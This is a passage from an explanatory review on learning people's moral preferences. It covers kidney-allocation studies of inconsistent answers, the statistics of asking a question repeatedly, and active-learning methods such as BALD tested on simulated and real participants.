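Six repeated questions are a small sample of a person's moral views, so Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session's 60 choices. They then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients, 5.76 million pairs in Study Two. If a participant decided the same way on Monday and Thursday, the two models' predictions should mostly match.

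The models may not agree perfectly, because 60 choices don't fully determine how someone decides. To see how much disagreement this causes, the team invented a participant who always follows one rule. In Study Two, the rule favours whoever has waited longer, then breaks ties by dependents, years gained, weight and work hours, in that order. The table shows the average agreement between random forests, a standard type of model.

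| Models compared | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Different sessions of the invented participant | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Different sessions of the same real participant | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different real participants | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Boerstler and colleagues take the gap of 7 to 9 percentage points between real and invented participants as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the invented participants never choose at random, so random choices by real people could also contribute to the gap. If a real person had fixed weights but gave a few unusual answers in each session, models trained on different sessions would learn from different unusual answers and disagree more often. The gap shows that answers from one session don't fully predict answers in the next, but it doesn't show that anyone's values changed.

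The table understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. It shows a difference of only about 6 points, but the models in the last row were trained on all of a participant's sessions, up to 600 choices, while those in the row above were trained on 60. Predictions from models trained on so few choices differ more from each other, even when the person hasn't changed.

### Noise, a change of mind or a preference still forming

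A changed answer can have several causes, and an agent should respond to each differently. It may be noise, such as a lapse of attention or a passing mood. It may be a change of mind, in which the person now holds a different view for a reason. Or the person may have had no settled preference at the start and formed one while answering. Each of these could produce a stability of 80% over ten answers:

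| Answers in order | Likely explanation | Answer to keep |
|---|---|---|
| A A B A A A A B A A | Noise | A |
| A A A A A A A A B B | Change of mind | B |
| B A B A A A A A A A | Preference formed while answering | A |

An agent that kept the most frequent answer would be wrong about the person who changed their mind, while keeping the first answer would be wrong for the person whose preference was still forming. The stability score can't be used to tell these two people apart, because it is the same whatever order the answers come in. Even the order is weak evidence, since two unusual answers placed at random among ten would be the last two about once in 45 times. With dozens of participants and several questions, a few apparent changes of mind would occur by chance.

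In the larger study by Keswani and colleagues, models of the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. This is some evidence that more than noise is involved, because pure noise would make two sessions differ equally whether they were two days or a week apart. But the correlation was only 0.12, so the time between sessions explains very little of the disagreement.

Keswani and colleagues also divided participants into four groups, according to whether their answers and their session models were more or less stable than the median. Two patterns stand out:

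- The 147 people who were stable on both measures relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them. They may also have been getting tired and looking for a shortcut.
- The 153 people who were unstable on both measures used many features throughout and kept changing how much weight they gave them. They may not have formed a preference yet, or they may have considered each case afresh because the stakes were high.

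The evidence for the second pattern is weaker than it looks. The team reports a strong correlation between the number of sessions and the shift in these people's weights, but it measured the shift by adding up the squared changes from each session to the next. That total can never fall, and it would grow with more sessions even if people answered at random.

Neural networks trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. When the team trained a network on a single session and tested it on later ones, its errors for the unstable group increased as more questions passed. The increase was significant for three of the four training sessions. This again suggests some real change in values, because noise would make predictions worse but not increasingly worse. Growing fatigue could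 have the same effect, though, even if people's values stayed the same.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that an individual's choices alone can't settle the matter, because they don't show why the person's answer changed, so someone has to ask the person for reasons.

### Hearing people change their minds

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) did ask people to explain their choices in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*. They interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation and gave each of them three choices between patients. Two of the choices came from Study Two, and one of these was the question in the first table, with an added line saying that neither patient had committed a crime. On that question, twelve people chose patient A and eight chose patient B.

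Participants' explanations suggest how one person could give different answers on different days. One participant found the question hard and, "in a spot of indecisiveness", decided by the years of life gained, which favours patient B. Another thought that the positives and negatives cancelled out and decided by the waiting list, which favours patient A. Someone with no firm rule for breaking ties might use one feature one day and the other on another day, and feel that they had given a proper reason both times.

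Four of the 20 changed an opinion during the interview. Two reversed their view on whether dependents should count when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another had said that work hours shouldn't matter, then noticed while comparing two patients that the ability to work might indicate quality of life. This last change looks much more like reasoning than noise, because the person had found a consideration they had overlooked. An agent that had stored their earlier opinion would have been out of date.

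Six people were unsure of their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients could change their decision. Missing information is another reason answers change. If a question doesn't mention the age of a patient's children, a participant may imagine toddlers in one session and teenagers in the next, and answer differently even though their values haven't changed. An agent could prevent this by supplying the missing fact, which is the purpose of the questions that ClarifyDelphi generates.

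Interviews can reveal reasons that a list of choices doesn't show, but 20 interviews are too few to establish how common each cause is. The interviews also took place only once, so they don't show whether the new opinions lasted. And people's accounts of their own reasoning may be unreliable. In the larger survey, the participants with the most stable answers relied on few features but rated many as important, so the importance they reported matched their choices less well than for participants with unstable answers.

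### When people would rather not choose

Boerstler and colleagues required participants to choose a patient every time, even if they saw no difference between the two. The answers of someone who always considered either patient acceptable would therefore vary, though their view had not changed. The team points out that such indifference could itself be a stable strategy.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier experiments in which people could flip a coin instead of choosing. People used the coin fairly evenly across the scenarios, even when the patients differed in only one respect. This suggests that close calls aren't the only cause of indecision. Some people may be reluctant to decide a stranger's fate at all. The paper lists this as a possible cause, along with conflicting values and patients who are hard to tell apart.

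The team gave the same scenarios to several language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models hardly ever chose the coin flip. The team then replaced it with other ways to avoid deciding, such as saying that both patients deserve the kidney, that neither does, that they are too similar, or that the model needs more information. The models still rarely declined to choose. Newer models may behave differently, but a language model that answers for a user could hide the user's doubts by giving a definite choice.

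Fine-tuning helped only partly. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on another ten from each. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 45% to 66% accuracy when the coin was an option. The models now expressed indecision, but more than 60% of their undecided answers were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided.

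This was a difficult test because each model was trained on everyone's answers together and received only a description of the patients, not of the person answering. If one person flips a coin where another firmly chooses a patient, such a model can't predict both answers correctly. A model trained on one user's answers might do better. Until that is shown, an agent should include an "undecided" option in the question instead of guessing when the user would want one.

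### What an agent stores when it asks once

If a user gives their usual answer to a hard question 86% of the time, as the average participant did, an agent that asks only once has a 14% chance of storing the other answer. QSOM-MORL, for example, can apply one stored answer to hundreds of later dilemmas, so an answer given in a passing mood could determine how the agent handles all of them.

The agent could ask the same question three times and keep the majority answer. It then stores the unusual answer only if the user gives it at least twice, which has a probability of

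3 × 0.14² × 0.86 + 0.14³ ≈ 0.053.

With five questions, the probability falls to about 0.022. The agent can ask fewer questions by stopping once the remaining ones can't change the majority. In a best of three, two matching answers are enough, so the agent needs a third question only 24% of the time and asks 2.2 questions on average. A best of five takes an average of 3.4 questions.

The calculation assumes that there are two options, that the usual answer is the one the user would stand by, that its probability stays the same, and that each answer is independent of the others. Independence is doubtful if the agent asks three times in one evening, because the user may be in the same mood or remember what they said. To get roughly independent answers, the agent would have to wait days between questions and act on a provisional answer in the meantime.

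Another assumption is that every user has a stability of 86%, and Study Two shows that this is false. Suppose instead that half of all users always give the same answer, and the other half give their usual answer 72% of the time. The average is still 86%, and the standard deviation is 14 percentage points, as it was on the question in the first table. Repeating the question now helps much less:

| Method | Risk of storing the unusual answer if everyone is 86% stable | Average risk if half are 100% stable and half 72% |
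|---|---|---|
| One question | 14% | 14% |
| Majority of three | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| Majority of five | 2.2% | 6.9% |

The extra questions don't help with the half of people who answer consistently. For the others, the risk is still 19% after three questions and 14% after five. An agent that reported the 2.2% figure would understate its average error by a factor of three.

### Whether to ask again

The heating example from the first section shows roughly when repeating a question is worthwhile. In that example, a wrong choice loses 2 units of utility and an interruption loses 0.3. If everyone is 86% stable, a best of three reduces the expected loss by 0.17 units per night, but the extra questions lose 0.37 units in total. The agent should therefore ask again if it will reuse the answer on at least three nights. With the mixed group of users, the minimum is five nights.

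These figures treat every wrong choice as equally bad, but people change their answers mostly on close calls, where they may value the other option almost as much. In the Bradley–Terry model, a user who gives the usual answer 60% of the time has utilities that differ by only 0.4. Asking three times reduces this user's risk of a wrong choice from 40% to 35%, which saves about 0.02 units per night. The agent would have to reuse the answer for 23 nights to make up for the interruptions. On this view, repeating a question is least worthwhile when the user's answers vary the most.

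That reasoning assumes that a user who wavers is nearly indifferent. A user may instead waver because both options involve a serious loss. One interviewee chose the patient with a dependent and added, "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish such a person from someone who doesn't care. Boerstler and colleagues also object that the patients care about the outcome even if the person choosing between them is indifferent. The same applies to anyone else in the house when the owner decides about the heating.

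Repetition could also help the agent identify inconsistent users, but so far this has been of little use for prediction. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, used data from the same research group at Duke University and the same survey design. They added each person's stability to the inputs of a model that predicts choices for the whole group. With one algorithm, accuracy rose from 91.5% to 91.7% in one dataset and was practically unchanged in the other. With another, it rose slightly in the first dataset and fell from 87.0% to 86.3% in the second.

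An "undecided" option would keep some arbitrary answers out of the agent's records, but the agent still wouldn't know what to do that night. If the user is undecided because the options are too similar, the agent can pick either and needn't ask about such cases again. If the user lacks information, the agent should supply it and repeat the question. If the user is torn, the agent needs a temporary default and has to ask again later. The agent can't tell which reason applies from a single "undecided" button, so it would need to ask a follow-up question. Tired users might also press the button just to dismiss the agent, which would then ask about the same dilemma the next night.

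A later review can catch changes of mind, which a majority vote handles badly. If a user has answered A five times and then changes their mind, they have to answer B six times before B has a majority. Giving more weight to recent answers fixes this but makes the agent more sensitive to noise. In the extreme case, an agent that keeps only the latest answer has the same 14% risk as one that asks once. Keswani and colleagues note that either approach works only if the agent can distinguish a change of mind from noise.

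To check whether an old answer still holds, the agent could repeat the question after a few weeks without showing the earlier answer, which the user might otherwise confirm out of habit. If the two answers match, the check has taken one extra query. If they differ, the agent can show both and ask which should apply from now on, and why. The user might reply that the earlier answer was a slip, that they have changed their mind, or that circumstances were different that night because a guest was staying. Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out such inconsistencies to people who deliberate at length over each case. At a stability of 86%, about a quarter of the rechecked answers to hard questions would need this second query even if the user's preferences had not changed.

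## Whether choosing informative questions helps with moral preferences

An agent that chooses informative questions, a method called active learning, should need to ask fewer. In the tests of MORAL, chosen questions worked better than random ones, but the simulated user followed one fixed rule. People who make decisions about kidney patients are less consistent, and some may change their priorities as they go. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated such people to test whether active learning still reduces the number of questions. It did when the simulated people behaved much as the program assumed, but after large changes in their preferences it sometimes did worse than asking at random.

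### Three ways to choose the next comparison

Each simulated person chooses between pairs of cases, such as two patients who need a kidney. A case has 3 to 15 features, each with a value from 1 to 10. The person has a weight for every feature, which the team drew at random between −1 and 1, and picks the case with the higher weighted sum. A program tries to work out the weights by repeating these steps for 5 to 50 comparisons:

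1. It chooses a pair of cases.
2. It records which case the person picks.
3. It adds the answer to its list.
4. It finds the weights that best fit the whole list.

The fitting method, a linear support vector machine, finds weights that put the chosen cases ahead by the widest possible margin. The team tested three versions of the program, which differ only in how they choose the pair to ask about. One picks a pair at random. The other two draw 1,000 random pairs at every step, score them, and ask about the best one.

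The boundary version picks the pair of cases whose scores are closest under the current weights, because the answer for that pair is the least certain. Suppose the current weights on comfort and the environment are equal. If a warm week scores 4 higher than a frugal week on comfort and 4 lower on the environment, the pair lies exactly on the decision boundary. So does a pair of weeks that differ by only 0.1 on each, in opposite directions, although hardly anyone would care which of those two they got.

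The third version can tell these questions apart. It uses Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, which Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. The program considers many candidate models of the person, each with its own weights, and scores a question by

information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction).

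A prediction is the probability that the person picks A. Models that fit the earlier answers better count for more in both averages. H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| What the models predict | Entropy of the average prediction | Average entropy of the predictions | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half are certain of A, half of B | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
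| Half give A 90%, half give A 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| All give A 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All give A 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

In the first row, the answer rules out half of the models. In the third row, the person's answer is just as hard to predict, but it can't provide evidence for one model over another. MORAL's rule uses only the average prediction, so it would give the first three rows the same score.

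Suppose the agent has two equally likely models of the user. One puts a weight of 0.8 on comfort and 0.2 on the environment, and the other reverses those weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the user would choose the warm week with probability 0.92 if the first is correct and 0.08 if the second is, so the answer provides 0.59 bits of information on average about which is correct. The question about the two nearly identical weeks provides less than 0.001 bits.

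BALD scores each question by how much the answer is expected to reduce the program's uncertainty about the weights. Calculating that reduction directly would mean updating the program's beliefs for each possible answer to every question, or 2,000 updates for 1,000 pairs. Houlsby and colleagues rearranged the formula so that it uses only uncertainty about the answer, which the program can calculate from its current beliefs.

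Keswani and colleagues simulated 50 people for each setting. They measured accuracy as the share of 1,000 new comparisons for which the learned weights correctly predicted the person's answer. When the simulated people had fixed weights, answered without noise and used only features available to the program, both active methods were more accurate than random questions in every case. The team then changed these conditions one at a time.

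### When preferences change partway

In one set of simulations, each person changed their weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Some kept only their most important feature, as people might do to save effort. Others went from one feature to all of them, or switched to completely new weights. Before the change, both active methods were always more accurate than random questions. Afterwards, the results depended on the number of features:

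| Change | With 5 features | With 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Only the most important feature remains | BALD overtook random questions within 10 comparisons on average if the change came after the first 10, but recovered more slowly from later changes | If the change came after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods did no better than random questions, or worse, up to the fiftieth |
| Completely new weights | BALD overtook random questions within 20 comparisons on average | Both active methods did no better than random questions, or worse |

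Old answers mislead all three methods when a person's preference changes. If the change comes after 30 comparisons, 60% of the answers collected by the end still reflect the old preference. Active learning has a further problem because it also uses those answers to choose what to ask next.

In the heating example, suppose a user's answers over the winter have made the agent 99% sure of the comfort-first weights. The comparison between the warm and frugal weeks, which was worth 0.59 bits at the start, is now worth only 0.03, so BALD will probably choose a question about some finer point instead. If the user has just started to put the environment first, the agent would probably not ask the question that would reveal the change. An agent that asks at random would still sometimes ask such questions.

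Smaller changes did much less damage. When people went from using all their features to using only their four most important ones, or the reverse, both active methods recovered well and stayed ahead of random questions in every setting. A household that gradually loses interest in a minor concern is therefore much easier to handle than one that reverses its priorities.

Besides giving more weight to recent answers, a program could discard the first few, as Keswani and colleagues suggest. But if it throws away the first 20 of 50 answers and the person's preferences were stable, it has wasted 40% of the person's effort.

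A program could also mix in some random questions to test its predictions. Suppose its accuracy on random comparisons is 90% and drops to 70% after a change. In ten random questions, it would make at least three mistakes 62% of the time after the change, but only 7% of the time without one. The test needs random questions because BALD picks questions on which its models disagree, so mistakes on those are normal. But ten extra questions could easily cancel out the questions saved by active learning.

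### When the model of the user is wrong

The program assumes that every feature adds to a case's score in proportion to its value, but many people don't decide this way. Someone may give priority to any patient who has children, however many there are. This person cares about the difference between no children and one, but not about the difference between one and three. A linear model has to treat the second difference as twice as large as the first, whatever weight it learns.

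More questions can't fix this, because no list of weights describes the person's preferences. A program that chooses its own questions may also never ask one that reveals the problem. Once it has learned that having children counts in a patient's favour, all of its models predict that the person would choose a patient with three children over an otherwise identical patient with one. Because the models agree, BALD is unlikely to select that comparison.

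Keswani and colleagues tested three kinds of mismatch and compared the methods after 30 comparisons:

- Some people followed if-then rules, which the team represented as shallow decision trees. With many features, BALD was slightly more accurate than random questions. With few features, both active methods did about the same as random questions or worse.
- For others, the importance of one feature depended on another, as when dependents count for more if the patient is young. Both active methods could still beat random questions if there were far fewer of these interactions than features. All methods became less accurate as the number of interactions grew.
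- In the third case, people used features that the program couldn't see. The more features were missing, the lower the accuracy and the smaller the difference between the methods.

The third case is like that of the guest in the spare room whom no sensor recorded. The agent can't find out about the guest by choosing better questions if none of the questions it can ask mentions a guest.

More flexible models could represent rules and interactions. The team suggests letting BALD consider both linear models and trees, but hasn't tested this, and says that finding good questions efficiently among so many models is an open problem. More flexible models also have more parameters to learn. For example, ten features form 45 pairs, so a model with an interaction for each pair has 55 weights instead of ten.

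Some moral views don't fit any model of single comparisons. For example, someone may want a rule that doesn't always sacrifice the same group, so the right choice in one case depends on what the rule does in the others. Flanigan and Si (2026) proved in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that such comparisons can fail to reveal the most extreme views of this kind at all, even if the learner knows that the person might hold one. The household that accepts two cold nights but not a third presents a milder version of the problem. An agent asking about tonight would need to include the previous nights in the question.

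### When answers vary

People may answer the same question differently on different days for at least two reasons, and Keswani and colleagues simulated both. With response noise, the person has fixed weights but makes a random error when comparing the two scores. With preference noise, the weights themselves change with each question, varying randomly around their usual values.

BALD was more accurate than random questions even at the highest levels of response noise tested. When the error had a standard deviation of 2, it became more accurate than them after as few as 20 comparisons. With five to ten features, an error of this size reverses roughly one in ten answers to random comparisons. The boundary method was better than random questions only when the noise was low.

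This difference is consistent with how the two methods choose questions. Houlsby and colleagues warn that a program that looks only for uncertain answers may keep asking about cases near the decision boundary, where noise has the most influence. BALD subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the weights were known, so it gives low scores to questions that are close calls under all of its models.

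Preference noise removed almost all of the advantage, leaving both active methods about as accurate as random questions at nearly every noise level tested. The team drew each weight with a standard deviation of σ/√d, where σ is the noise level and d is the number of features. With four features and σ = 1, a weight that averages 0.6 falls between 0.1 and 1.1 about two-thirds of the time. Once σ exceeded 1, all three methods had trouble learning the average weights.

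The two results are not directly comparable, because the same σ has a much larger effect on weights than on responses. With features that run from 1 to 10, a σ of 0.5 in the weights reverses about as many answers as a σ of 2 in the responses. The kind of noise probably matters too. A program can overcome noise in the responses by asking about cases that are further apart, since doubling the difference on every feature doubles the difference between the scores and leaves the error unchanged. When the noise is in the weights, the error doubles as well, so the answer is no more reliable.

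The kidney studies don't establish which kind of noise is more common in people. Someone who decides by waiting time one day and by years of life gained another day seems to have preference noise, which active learning did little to help with. BALD is better suited to someone who always weighs the features the same way but occasionally misjudges a close call.

### Close calls and the option not to choose

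BALD can't avoid close calls altogether. As a program learns, the models that still fit the person's answers score the options more and more as the person does, so their predictions can differ only on cases where the person's own scores are close. People in the 2025 kidney survey by Keswani and colleagues answered such questions least consistently, so BALD's questions may get less reliable answers than random ones would. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) looks for informative questions that the person can answer with confidence, because answers to ambiguous comparisons are unreliable. Its tests covered text summaries and robot tuning, not moral choices.

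Forcing people to choose in close calls can also bias what the program learns. Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people who cared about five features and sometimes couldn't decide between two candidates. A BALD learner assumed that they always answered according to the Bradley–Terry model, but when they were undecided they used some other method. The learner then had to choose the best of five candidates for each person. The table shows how much utility it lost through its mistakes, as a share of the difference between the best and worst choices:

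| What people did when undecided | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Let their most important decisive feature settle it | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small because most choices don't depend on the exact weights. The worst cases are more serious for an agent that acts alone, since neither the agent nor the user can tell in advance when one will occur. The learner also estimated people's values poorly, with weights that were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error.

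Letting people say they were undecided improved the learning considerably. Suppose one week scores 4 points higher on comfort and 2 points lower on the environment than another, and the user's weights on comfort and the environment add up to 1. If the user picks the first week, the agent learns that the weight on comfort is probably above ⅓. If the user can't decide, the weight is probably close to ⅓, which is much more precise.

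With moderate indecision, the error in the weights (maximum 2) fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and was 0.014 after 100. A learner that forced people to choose still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though these people answered exactly as it assumed. A learner that threw away undecided answers had an error of 0.34. Letting people report being torn separately from being indifferent made almost no difference, so a single "undecided" button may be enough for learning weights.

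These simulated people reported their indecision honestly, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si point out that real people might claim to be undecided to avoid the effort of deciding. The advantage over forced choices also disappeared when the simulated people were undecided about nearly everything. Because BALD chose the questions for all of the learners, the results measure the benefit of a richer answer but don't show whether BALD works better than random questions.

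### What tests with people have found

Keswani and colleagues simulated the people who answered the questions. These simulated people changed their preferences once and abruptly, whereas real changes may be gradual or temporary. Each simulation also broke mainly one assumption at a time, but a real user might follow if-then rules, change their mind and make mistakes over the same period. The researchers call for studies in which real people answer both actively selected and randomly selected questions.

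Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, asked online workers how hospitals should allocate critical care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants compared policies by 14 outcomes, including life-years saved and the survival rates of different age groups. The 25 policies made 300 possible pairs to compare.

This study used a different active method from BALD. It keeps every list of weights that fits the answers so far, allowing for some inconsistency. For each possible question, it assumes the person will give the least helpful answer and calculates how good a policy it could then guarantee them. It asks the question with the best guarantee. It aims to recommend a good policy, which may not require precise weights.

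Each person answered ten active and ten random questions, with three puzzles in between to clear their memory. Some people answered the active questions first, and others the random ones. The program recommended a policy based on each set of answers, and the person then compared the two policies without being told which was which. Of the 193 people in the analysis, 94 preferred the policy from the active questions and 61 preferred the one from the random questions. The other 38 were indifferent, in some cases because the two policies were the same. Among those with a preference, 61% favoured the active method, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

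This is the most direct evidence that well-chosen questions can help with real moral preferences, but it doesn't resolve the main worries from the simulations. Participants took six and a half minutes on average, so their preferences had little time to change. They also judged a single recommendation each, which doesn't show how well the program would have predicted their answers to new dilemmas. The program made both recommendations by guarding against the worst case, as the active questions were designed to do. The random questions might have done better with a different way of turning answers into a recommendation.

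A more recent study with 450 people, *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), tested a way to learn more from each answer instead of choosing better questions. Participants chose between actions in moral dilemmas. After a choice, the program can state in plain language what it would infer, for example that the person likes actions that protect privacy. The person can then remove the inference or correct its strength. These corrections made the program better at predicting choices it hadn't seen.

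Corrections like these could help with some of the problems in the simulations. A user who turned on the heating because a guest was staying could reject the inference that they care little about the environment. But checking inferences takes effort too, so fewer questions might not mean less work for the user. The program still describes people by weights, on ten dimensions for moral dilemmas, so it cannot record an if-then rule.

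Researchers could test active learning on existing data. The participants in Study Two of the kidney research answered up to 600 comparisons each, most of them random. A program could use BALD to choose 50 questions from one person's record, learn from the recorded answers and try to predict the rest. Repeating this with 50 randomly chosen questions would show whether active learning works when real people answer inconsistently. It wouldn't show how people react to a long series of difficult questions, because the participants answered a mix of hard and easy ones.
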